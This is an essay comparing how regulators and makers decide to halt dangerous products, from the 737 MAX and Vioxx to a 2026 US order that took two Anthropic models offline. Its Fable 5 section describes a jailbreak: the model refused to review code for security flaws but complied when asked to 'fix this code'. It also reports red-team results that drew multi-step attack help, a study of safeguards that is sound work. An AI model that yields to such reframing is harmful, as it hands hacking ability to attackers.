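On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The next day China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft, as Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported. China had 96 of them. The same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to act on.

On March 12, countries including Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Singapore grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, suspended all MAX flights in Europe as a precaution. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump that day to defend the aircraft's safety, according to Fortune (2019). That evening, the FAA's acting head said the agency still saw no basis for grounding it.

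According to the Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft because the two crashes looked alike. One had drafted an estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, more than 13 times the risk that FAA guidelines allow. Managers never reviewed the draft, because it lacked detailed flight data.

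On the morning of March 13, Boeing called Bahrami, showed him the overlaid paths of the two flights, and told him investigators had found a part at the crash site showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami said he went straight to the FAA's acting head and told him to ground the fleet. Boeing (2019) announced that it had recommended suspending all 371 aircraft, though it still had "full confidence" in their safety. Trump announced the grounding and the FAA issued its order shortly afterwards, according to Channels TV's *Key Dates in the Boeing 737 MAX Crisis* (2019).

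Foreign regulators acted first, and Boeing and the FAA followed together on the third day. Boeing deserves some credit for supplying the evidence that changed Bahrami's mind. But most of the world had already grounded the aircraft, so Boeing lost little by recommending a stop, and doing so let it appear cautious.

The foreign regulators knew no more than the FAA and probably less, since the FAA had certified the aircraft and had much closer contact with Boeing. They grounded the aircraft sooner because they had lower thresholds. They also had less to lose than the FAA, which would have been grounding an American manufacturer's best-selling aircraft after declaring it safe. Some foreign governments may even have gained, since Europe is home to Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. The foreign regulators turned out to be right about the aircraft,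 but that doesn't prove that their thresholds were right.

The FAA's leaders had not accepted the estimate of a 25% chance of a crash within two months. If they had, their failure to act on it would surely have shown bias. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*, adds that other data suggested the crashes had different causes. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual practice of waiting for detailed data, which counts against the idea that it was doing Boeing a special favour. For anyone relying on a regulator, that practice is more worrying than a favour to one company, because it keeps every dangerous aircraft flying for longer.

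Nobody died in a 737 MAX during those three days. The decision that mattered came in December, when Boeing, the FAA and every foreign regulator left the aircraft in service. After the second crash the FAA became far more cautious, and American airlines could not fly the aircraft again until late 2020. Once the FAA could expect blame, it moved from one side of the public's threshold toward the other, even though it was regulating the same company.

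The FAA has not become cautious about everything. In 2023, bird strikes on two 737 MAX flights set off a device in the engine that let smoke and fumes into the aircraft. One FAA team wanted every airline to change its takeoff procedures until Boeing and the engine maker had a permanent fix. Another team, which had the final say, refused because the change would give pilots more to do and might create new dangers, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events in Boeing 737*, found that the second team had not addressed all the concerns of the FAA's accident investigators and calls for further assessment. Either team could have been right about the danger, but the proposed restriction was temporary and much easier to impose than a grounding.

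### When the maker asked first

Boeing behaved differently in November 2025, after a UPS cargo plane crashed on takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, killing the three pilots and at least 11 people on the ground. The plane was an MD-11, a model Boeing acquired when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

Three days after the crash, Boeing recommended that all three operators of the cargo version stop flying it, according to Air Cargo News. UPS immediately grounded its MD-11s, about 9% of its fleet. The FAA issued its grounding order the next day, after both the manufacturer and the operator had acted.

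Boeing stopped making the MD-11 many years ago, so grounding it didn't cost Boeing any sales. The 737 MAX was its best-selling aircraft, and thousands were still on order. The two cases support the view that a maker's willingness to stop depends on what it earns from the product. A developer might give up an old model much more readily than its newest one.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA acted quickly before the crash. Investigators are examining a bearing in the structure that holds the engine to the wing. FlightGlobal reported that in 2011 Boeing told airlines to inspect this bearing but did not require them to replace it, because it had concluded that a failure would not endanger a flight. A former crash investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had concluded the opposite in a 1980 bulletin about the same kind of failure. According to Aviation Week, the investigation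 has found 10 other in-service failures of these bearings. A UPS engineering director testified that the airline had relied on the manufacturer's judgment.

Each failure was only weak evidence of danger, and for years nobody died. Boeing may simply have misjudged the risk in 2011. It was already earning little from the aircraft, so it had less reason than usual to deceive itself. A maker that would lose almost nothing by stopping can still leave a dangerous product in use if it underestimates the risk.

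### Vioxx and Makena

The painkiller Vioxx is the clearest case of a maker giving up a valuable product. Merck withdrew it worldwide on September 30, 2004, without an order from any regulator. Vioxx had earned $2.5 billion the year before and was Merck's second-biggest seller, according to Pharmafile's *Markets stunned as Merck withdraws blockbuster Vioxx* (2004). About two million people were taking it.

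The FDA announced that the independent board monitoring the safety of a long Vioxx trial had recommended halting it because patients on the drug were having more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo. California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports that Merck's chief executive said the company could probably have continued to sell the drug with a new warning on the label. If so, Merck stopped selling Vioxx when it expected the regulator to let it continue.

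A February 2005 vote by the FDA's advisers gave some support to that expectation. They voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 advisers had worked as consultants for companies that made such drugs. Without those ten, the vote would have gone 14 to 8 against Vioxx. This suggests that ties to industry can raise a regulator's threshold for keeping a drug off the market, though the companies may also have hired experts who already thought well of the drugs.

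Merck was still late to withdraw Vioxx. A trial published in 2000 had found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. This was possible, since the trial had no placebo group, but it also let Merck keep its product. The FDA added information about the risk to the label in 2002 and left the drug on sale. Merck and the FDA both tolerated statistical evidence of harm for four years.

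After the placebo trial, Merck could no longer rely on its explanation. If it had kept selling Vioxx, any patient who then had a heart attack could have told a court that Merck knew about the danger. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits, about two years of the drug's sales. It would probably have paid more if it had waited another year to stop selling the drug. Merck may also have acted out of conscience, but a company that cared only about money could have made the same decision.

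Congress also blamed the regulator. Seven weeks after the withdrawal, the Senate Committee on Finance held a hearing, published as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2004), on what Merck and the FDA had each done.

The FDA wanted to take the drug Makena off the market, but its maker did not. The FDA had approved it in 2011 to prevent premature births, based on a small early study, and required a second trial to confirm the benefit. That trial, reported in 2019, found no benefit. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval.

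The company exercised its right to a hearing, which the FDA held in October 2022. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, counted two and a half years between the proposal and the final decision in April 2023. The company could sell the drug throughout. Patients taking Makena risked blood clots and depression for a benefit that nobody had been able to confirm.

Makena's manufacturer, Covis (2023), pointed out that the drug had been the only approved treatment for women who had already had a premature birth. Doctors and patients with nothing else to try had an understandable reason to want it kept, and withdrawing it would harm patients if the second trial had missed a benefit for some women. But the company had just as much reason to resist withdrawal whether or not the drug worked.

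By the earlier test, a slow regulator should be slow both to approve a product and to remove it. The FDA approved Makena quickly and removed it slowly. However, the agency's drug staff had decided by 2020 that Makena should come off the market, and most of the delay after that came from a procedure that protected the maker, so the difference in speed may not show a bias toward leaving it on sale. Congress shortened that procedure in December 2022. A similar right to a hearing could make a shutdown power nearly useless for AI, because a developer would probably replace its model well before a two-and-a-half-year delay like Makena's ended.

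### A vaccine paused over six cases

On April 13, 2021, the CDC and FDA, the two American agencies responsible for vaccine safety, recommended that doctors stop giving Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. They were reviewing six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses (CDC and FDA, 2021). That is about one case per 1.1 million doses, at a time when Covid-19 was killing several hundred Americans a day. Ten days later the agencies let vaccination resume with a warning.

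The regulators stopped a useful vaccine because of six cases, before they knew whether it had caused any of them. Regulators who feared complaints from a large company would not have done this. Johnson & Johnson did not fight the decision and delayed the vaccine's release in Europe the same day.

Several things made the decision easier. The clots came with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination was very unusual, and doctors in Europe had already seen it after another company's vaccine. So each case was easy to recognise and connect with the injection, unlike a heart attack in a patient taking Vioxx. Doctors also needed a warning at once, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

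Americans could also get two other vaccines, which supplied the great majority of doses. The public therefore lost little from a short pause, which lowers both the threshold at which a regulator should pause and the threshold at which it does. The paused vaccine also had only an emergency authorisation, which the FDA could revise at any time, whereas withdrawing Makena's approval required a hearing.

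Some critics thought the pause would frighten people away from vaccines in general. If it did, the agencies may have caused more deaths than they prevented, which would mean their threshold for pausing was too low. The vaccine's return to use doesn't settle whether the pause was justified, since a pause is meant to find out whether a permanent stop is necessary. The case shows that regulators can act very quickly when an injury is distinctive and a replacement is available.

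### Banks that stay open

Banking supplies hundreds of cases, while aircraft and drugs supply only a few, and economists have used the banking cases to measure what makes a regulator hesitate to close a bank. The owners of a failing bank have little reason to close it. They have already lost most of their money, and they get some of it back if the bank recovers, while depositors or the government bear any further losses. So the decision to close usually falls to a regulator.

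In their 2005 paper *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. They found that governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one, even when they accounted for the state of the economy and of each bank.

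Elections don't improve a bank's finances, so this is good evidence that officials need stronger grounds to close a bank when the closure would embarrass the government. The effect may be weaker in countries with more independent regulators. But shutting down an AI assistant used by millions of voters would be at least as noticeable as closing a bank, and Brown and Dinç's finding suggests there would be fewer such shutdowns in the months before an election.

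Their second paper, *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), used the same countries. A government was less likely to close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was also weak. Some of this reluctance could be sensible, since closing several banks at once might start a panic and leave nobody to buy them. Brown and Dinç tried to allow for that danger and still found the effect, which was stronger when the government had a large budget deficit. This suggests that some governments were putting off an expense they could not afford.

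A regulator can fairly easily stop an AI model with a dangerous fault that its competitors lack, because customers can switch. If every leading model has the fault, stopping one achieves little and stopping them all would be very disruptive. The bank results suggest that the regulator would then wait, even though the total danger is greater.

The best comparison of thresholds comes from the United States, where federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks. The law fixes the rotation, so neither can choose the easier banks. Both use the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading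 more often when their turn came.

This design removes the main difficulty with counting stops, because the bank is the same and only the supervisor changes. Agarwal and his co-authors thought part of the gap came from federal supervisors' greater resources, which might have helped them notice more problems. They also found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid, so the lenient ratings probably did not serve the public.

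They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. That fits the mixed evidence on the revolving door. Supervisors who live near a bank's borrowers and employees may be lenient because they can see whom a tough decision would hurt.

The study shows that two regulators with the same rules can have very different thresholds. For AI, a regulator in a developer's home state and a more distant one could differ as much as some regulators and some developers do. The study doesn't show whether regulators are more biased than companies, because both groups worked for governments and it looked at downgrades, not closures.

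### The hole in the reactor lid

In 2001, operators of several American nuclear plants found cracks in metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. A bad enough crack could let cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, wanted the most vulnerable ones to inspect their lids by December 31, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

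The commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let FirstEnergy run it until February 16. When workers inspected the reactor's lid, they found that acid in the leaking water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure.

The commission's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay came in large part from a wish to reduce what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, and that the commission seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The commission's chairman disputed these findings. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees had made to the commission about earlier inspections.

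A regulator should give some weight to an owner's losses, because they are part of what the public loses from a wrongful shutdown. If the inspector general was right, the commission gave them too much weight and so was biased toward running the plant. FirstEnergy was more biased, since the commission wanted the plant shut down sooner than the company did and won about half of the three months in dispute.

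### How often makers stop on their own

Most of these cases are famous because something went badly wrong. If a company withdraws a product before anyone is hurt, nobody holds a hearing or writes a history of the decision. When a regulator quietly persuades a company to stop, that is almost as unlikely to be recorded. A list of well-known failures therefore makes both regulators and companies look worse than they are. The distortion is probably greater for companies, because they can stop without saying why.

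Recall counts help correct this. Yearly figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, show that manufacturers start most recalls without the influence of an agency investigation. Food companies also start most recalls themselves. Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls in 2011, but the agency didn't issue its first order until 2018, against a seller of herbal products contaminated with salmonella. Food companies carried out hundreds of recalls a year in the meantime.

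But many of these companies were under legal pressure to act. American carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of finding it, and they face penalties if they hide one. If a food company refuses to recall a product, the FDA can now force it to. Fortune (2023) reported that Makena was the first drug the FDA had formally forced off the market after approving it on promising early data. In every earlier case, the maker withdrew the drug after the agency made clear that it intended to order removal. An official record would list those withdrawals as voluntary, although the regulator had wanted them first.

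A typical car recall also hurts the manufacturer much less than a shutdown, because the owner keeps the car and the manufacturer pays for a repair. It resembles a developer fixing a model's safeguards while customers continue to use it. High numbers of voluntary recalls show that companies often correct their products, but not that they readily give up a product that earns billions. The Vioxx withdrawal is better evidence of that, but it is a single case.

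Comparing who moved first is also difficult because a maker can stop selling a product without anyone's permission, while a regulator has to act only if the maker has not. Regulators therefore appear in the record mainly when makers are reluctant. In both open disagreements described here, over Makena and Davis-Besse, the regulator wanted to stop sooner. We should expect this even if makers usually stopped first, because no disagreement arises when a maker stops early.

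### Visible and gradual harm

The table compares these cases with the earlier prediction that both bodies would act quickly on sudden, traceable harm and slowly on other harm. It treats the periods before and after a crash separately. Six of the nine rows fit the prediction well, and three fit only in part.

The first 737 MAX crash is the hardest case to explain, because it was highly visible but no regulator grounded the aircraft. This was possibly because Boeing and the FAA put much of the blame on the pilots, which made the harm harder to trace to the product. The second crash made blaming the pilots much less believable. Vioxx is hard to explain for the opposite reason, since Merck eventually withdrew the drug on statistical evidence alone, without a visible disaster.

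These nine cases are a weak test because they were chosen for their fame. Classifying the harm after learning the outcome can also make the prediction look more accurate than it is. Part of the pattern would appear even if nobody feared blame, because an injury is stronger evidence of danger when it can be traced to its cause.

| Case | Kind of harm | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
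| 737 MAX after the first crash | A visible crash, then a forecast of more | Boeing and every regulator left it flying for over four months | Partly: the forecast was easy to ignore, but the crash was not |
| 737 MAX after the second crash | Sudden and traceable | Foreign regulators began acting within a day, and Boeing and the FAA acted on the third | Yes |
| MD-11 before the 2025 crash | Gradual wear, with no deaths | Boeing recommended inspections, and the aircraft kept flying for 14 years | Yes |
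| MD-11 after the 2025 crash | Sudden and traceable | Boeing moved on the third day and the FAA on the fourth | Yes |
| Vioxx | A rise in common illnesses | Merck withdrew it four years after the first strong warning, without an order | Partly: both were slow, but Merck stopped on statistics alone |
| Makena | No confirmed benefit and some side effects | The FDA forced it off the market four years after the failed trial, against the maker's wishes | Yes |
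| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | A rare, distinctive injury soon after the dose | Regulators paused it after six cases | Yes |
| Failing banks in emerging economies | Losses that build up out of sight | Governments acted less often before elections and when other banks were weak | Yes |
| Davis-Besse | Hidden damage and no accident | The regulator secured a shutdown six weeks before the owner wanted it and seven weeks after its own deadline | Partly: it was late, but it acted before anyone was hurt |

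## Examine the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Within five hours, the company had withdrawn them from all customers. The US government had never forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model. The order resembles the grounding of an aircraft, except that nobody had been hurt and the company thought its models were safe.

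### The quarrels before the launch

Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. No American business had received that label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic challenged the label in court.

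A second dispute concerned Mythos, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic had shared since April with selected organisations so they could repair their own systems. The government approved a list of 111 more organisations, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked. But Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

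On June 2, between these quarrels and the launch, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, an earlier plan had allowed 90 days for the examinations, but Trump dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones.

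### Nineteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to the selected organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block any that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

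On launch day, the leader of a testing team at Britain's AI Security Institute posted results from the team's own attempts to break the safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found another jailbreak and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five more companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

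On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the article. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

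Lutnick apparently wanted the models taken offline. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei read the letter, realised the models would have to go offline, and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. The order therefore effectively withdrew the models from users. It did not halt training, and American staff could still legally use the models inside the company, though their foreign colleagues could not.

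Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. Government testers at CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, according to the same official. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic now passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

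Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

### What the Amazon researchers found

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, made its case in a statement on X that Mowshowitz reprinted. He said that the government asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. He described this as operating a cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety.

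Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including one of Anthropic's own small, cheap models.

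The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to resolve the issue. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that it had, while a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was that there was no real issue. Both could be roughly true, because a company can agree to work on a fault and still refuse to take its product down in 90 minutes.

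Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was apparently the only outside expert to read Amazon's report. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris regarded this as ordinary defensive work and called the government's order misguided.

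The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic chose Moussouris and supplied the report. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for it (quoted in Willison, 2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) raises an objection to calling the technique defensive. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in someone else's code. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the report. Their signatures are useful evidence that other models have similar abilities, which many of them use at work, but little evidence of what Amazon found.

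Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's technique did little harm by itself. But the government could still have worried that if one team could get past the safeguards within days of release, another might get further. The model behind those safeguards was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

How worrying Amazon's finding was depends on how often good safeguards fail in small ways. Suppose officials had started with a 5% chance that somebody would soon break through Fable's safeguards completely, and that a minor jailbreak would come first in 95% of such cases. If minor jailbreaks are also found in 80% of models with sound safeguards, Amazon's finding raises the chance of a complete break to only about 6%. If they are found in just 20% of those models, the chance rises to 20%. Many security experts believe that every current model is open to some form of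 jailbreak, which favours the 6% estimate. Someone who had never seen a jailbreak might have put the risk closer to 20%.

CAISI's view would help, but it is known only through the two sides' accounts. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios emphasised that CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate. CAISI could have held both views, since strong safeguards can still fail against one technique.

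Amazon's report also explains only part of the order. The jailbreak got past Fable's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to organisations Anthropic had selected. Fear of foreign access better explains the restriction on Mythos 5. One of the legal grounds in the letter was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The dispute over the Korean company may therefore have mattered as much as the jailbreak.

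### A lower threshold or a higher estimate

The government may have been less willing than Anthropic to accept risk. Both knew about the same jailbreak, but only the government wanted the model taken offline. The government earned nothing from Fable 5, while Anthropic had launched the model three days earlier and was preparing to sell shares. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which suggests a general standard rather than a reaction to one report.

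But the two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Suppose Anthropic put the chance of a serious failure at 0.5% and would have stopped the model at 2%, while officials put the chance at 10% and would have stopped it at 5%. The government would stop the model and Anthropic would not, even though Anthropic had the lower threshold. Something like this is quite possible, because Sacks and Anthropic argued mostly about how serious the jailbreak was.

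The government's conduct before the launch is also hard to reconcile with a low threshold. Anthropic had told officials several times that Fable was coming, and a source close to the company said they did not object. Anthropic claimed they had explicitly approved it. The British results were public two days before Jassy's call. The new factor on June 11 was a personal warning to a cabinet member from the head of a very large company. Such a warning exposes officials to blame, so it could have lowered the government's threshold overnight without much new evidence of danger.

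Anthropic's decision to keep the model running is not good evidence of a high threshold either. The company had already accepted some losses for safety. Its classifiers annoyed users, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to study misuse, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as unpopular with customers. Moussouris and the tests on weaker models lend some support to its low estimate of the danger, though Anthropic arranged both.

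A less drastic measure may also have been available. Fable already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have sent it far more coding requests while training a better classifier. That would have annoyed programmers but kept Fable available for everything else. If Anthropic wanted to keep its product running and the government only wanted the fault fixed, Anthropic had good reason to offer this on June 12 and the government had good reason to accept.

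### Hostility to Anthropic

The administration had clashed with Anthropic before the June order. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Rozenshtein noted that after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although Anthropic and the R Street Institute pointed out that the same technique worked on it.

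One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set. By that reasoning, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 matters less because the model is less capable. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its more capable GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that the concern was not only about Anthropic. But the government made that request before GPT-5.6 was released, whereas it gave Anthropic a legal order after a launch. Since OpenAI complied, nobody knows what the government would have done if the company had refused.

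Officials' own complaints are better evidence of hostility, because many of them concerned Anthropic's manners. Officials objected to its blog post, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to an "attitude fix". Some of this is defensible, since a company that dismisses a warning is probably more dangerous than one that investigates it, and regulators should trust such a company less. But officials also resented Anthropic for consulting an expert they considered a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

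They also complained that Anthropic had not followed the June 2 executive order. This was unreasonable because the order's scheme was voluntary and the agencies were only ten days into the 60 they had to design it.

Other evidence counts against hostility as the main cause. The White House had tried to repair relations after the Pentagon dispute, and an official there denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had helped bring the company back into favour. The government also restored both models in under three weeks. If it had simply wanted to hurt Anthropic, it could have prolonged the tests until the share sale was in trouble. Hostility could still have led officials to act on less evidence, even if it wasn't the reason they acted.

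### A decision made in a day

The demand came on Friday afternoon, less than a day after Amazon's warning on Thursday evening. That is very little time to test a model, compare it with others and consult the agencies concerned. Anthropic complained on the night of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

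That does not establish what CAISI had found by 5:21 p.m. on June 12. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which could have been before or after the letter. Officials also reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Experts know of no way to build them, so whoever made that demand probably did not understand the technology well.

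Some parts of the government did understand it. The NSA had followed Mythos for months, and Anthropic had worked with federal testers on Fable before its release. The NSA and the testers may have known of dangers that neither Anthropic nor Moussouris could discuss in public. The question is whether Lutnick and Trump learned what they knew before the decision, or acted on Jassy's warning and asked the testers afterwards.

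If ignorance was the main cause of the order, officials should have changed their minds as they learned more. They did, but Anthropic was improving its classifier during the same weeks, so the reversal doesn't show whether they discovered that the model had been safe all along or waited until it was safe.

### Pressure to switch the models back on

Within days of the order, Sacks wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back in general release as soon as possible. A White House official told Axios that innovation was the administration's "number one priority". These were odd things to announce at the start of a safety investigation, because the company could see that the government also wanted the stop to end.

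The government had reasons to lift the order quickly. It was promoting American AI abroad, and Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, told Axios that cutting off every foreign user had undermined that programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Allied governments protested. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had used Fable, sued to strike down the order. When Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, a Commerce spokesman emphasised that the work had taken "just two weeks" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

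Officials also seem to have lowered their standard. They had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they accepted a classifier that reliably blocked one technique. They may have learned that their first demand was impossible, or wanted the dispute to end. Other techniques surely remained, so the danger that Sacks described still existed on July 1.

On the other hand, the government did not accept the first fix it was offered. It restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of defenders first and kept Fable 5 off for several more days. It took about a day to stop the models and 19 to restore them, whereas a government biased toward keeping them running would tend to stop them slowly and restore them quickly. The FAA took far longer to let the 737 MAX fly again, but modifying hundreds of aircraft and retraining their pilots takes much longer than changing software on Anthropic's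 own servers.

The criticism could still make officials slower to act next time, because they now know that withdrawing a popular model brings a lawsuit, protests from allies and an open letter from security experts within two weeks. Kessler, however, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary process.

### Why a safety regulator might act differently

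Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to Axios, and was also responsible for promoting American technology. Meanwhile, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about who should lead the government's response to AI. A standing safety regulator would normally have its own technical staff, published standards and a procedure for hearing the company's objections. It would probably have asked for written evidence before acting, and might have been less influenced by one call from a chief executive.

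Such a regulator could also have been much slower, especially if developers had hearing rights like those that kept Makena on sale. The June order shows that a president's cabinet can take a frontier model offline within a day if it wants to. It is poor evidence of what a regulator with a hearing procedure and less political support would do.

The legal basis for the order was also improvised. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had previously advised that remote use of software is not an export. Officials using a doubtful power have an extra reason to hesitate, because a court may publicly overrule them. They may also have more reason to settle quickly, before a court can rule. A regulator acting under a clear statute would face less pressure to do either.

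All the arguments for keeping Fable running came from people. Amodei phoned, engineers went to Washington and Moussouris wrote a review. Officials knew who was speaking and what each person stood to gain, so they could discount the arguments. We therefore can't infer anything from the episode about how officials or company executives would respond if the model itself argued for staying on.

### Records that would settle it

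Several documents would help distinguish between these explanations. Some may contain details that would help attackers, but a court or a congressional committee could read them in private.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Amazon's report | Whether the jailbreak exposed abilities that other models lacked |
| CAISI and NSA test results, with dates | Whether officials had tested the model before the letter, and whether they thought the original safeguards were adequate |
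| Notes of the calls on June 12 | Whether the government asked for a repair or only for a withdrawal, and what Anthropic refused |
| Anthropic's assessments between Amazon's warning and the order | How much danger the company thought it was accepting |
| Any government tests of GPT-5.5 with the same prompts | Whether officials judged a rival by the same standard |
| Testers' advice before June 26 and June 30 | Whether political leaders restored the models against that advice |

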